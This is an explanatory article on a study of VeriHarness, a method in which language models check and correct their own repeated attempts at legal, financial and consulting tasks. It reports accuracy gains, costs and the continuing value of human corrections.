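Zhang and colleagues tested checking with access to the documents. They had a model attempt each task ten times and then used the same model, with identical training, to check the results. The tasks were long pieces of professional work, such as legal memos and financial spreadsheets.

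Agreement between attempts was poor evidence that an answer was right. On a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks, all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 917 points, such as a figure or the reading of a clause, but 34% of those shared answers were wrong. A language model marked the answers using experts' criteria, so a few of these may be marking errors. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Choosing the attempt that agreed best with the others therefore raised the average score across five sets of tasks only from 49.6 to 50.4.

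Zhang and colleagues' system, VeriHarness, divides the checking between two separate runs of the model. One searches the files for evidence to settle points on which the attempts differ. The other tries to disprove the points on which they all agree. A third run weighs the findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it. In the researchers' example, the attempts differ on whether a company's revenue was 100 million or 120 million, and the final report settles it. All the attempts give the currency as dollars, but the source file shows euros.

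This raised the average score by 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and by 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Checking only the disagreements raised Opus's score from 49.6 to 54.3, and checking only the shared answers raised it to 52.6. A model can therefore catch some of the mistakes it makes consistently if it has evidence to check them against.

Even after checking and correction, Opus successfully completed only 47.5% of the banking, consulting and legal tasks, up from 35.8%. In about 70% of the shared errors that the checker missed, it had tested a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. The checker tended to stop checking where the original attempts had stopped.

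The method isn't especially cheap either. Choosing the best attempt cost $3.92 per task with Opus, and correcting it cost about three times as much. The attempts themselves cost more. The team spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 of them, or nearly $40 for ten. That may be good value for a legal memo that takes a professional hours to review, but a $15 human check would be cheaper for a routine insurance claim.

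The written guides helped the checker choose what to check. They list common errors in a type of document, such as a growth rate that covers different years from the ones in its label. Without them, the average score with Opus fell from 56.1 to 53.8. Zhang and colleagues also let the model improve the guides by studying its failures on tasks that already had marks. This added 6.8 points on new tasks from the banking, consulting and legal set. One lesson the model wrote down was that matching the answer from earlier attempts doesn't confirm that it is right.

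The model needed marked work to learn this, because its own attempts didn't show which shared answers were wrong. An insurer's handlers produce similar material whenever they correct a draft and record the reason. If the insurer stops all human checks, its AI checker will have no new corrections to learn from when the tool starts making a different kind of mistake.
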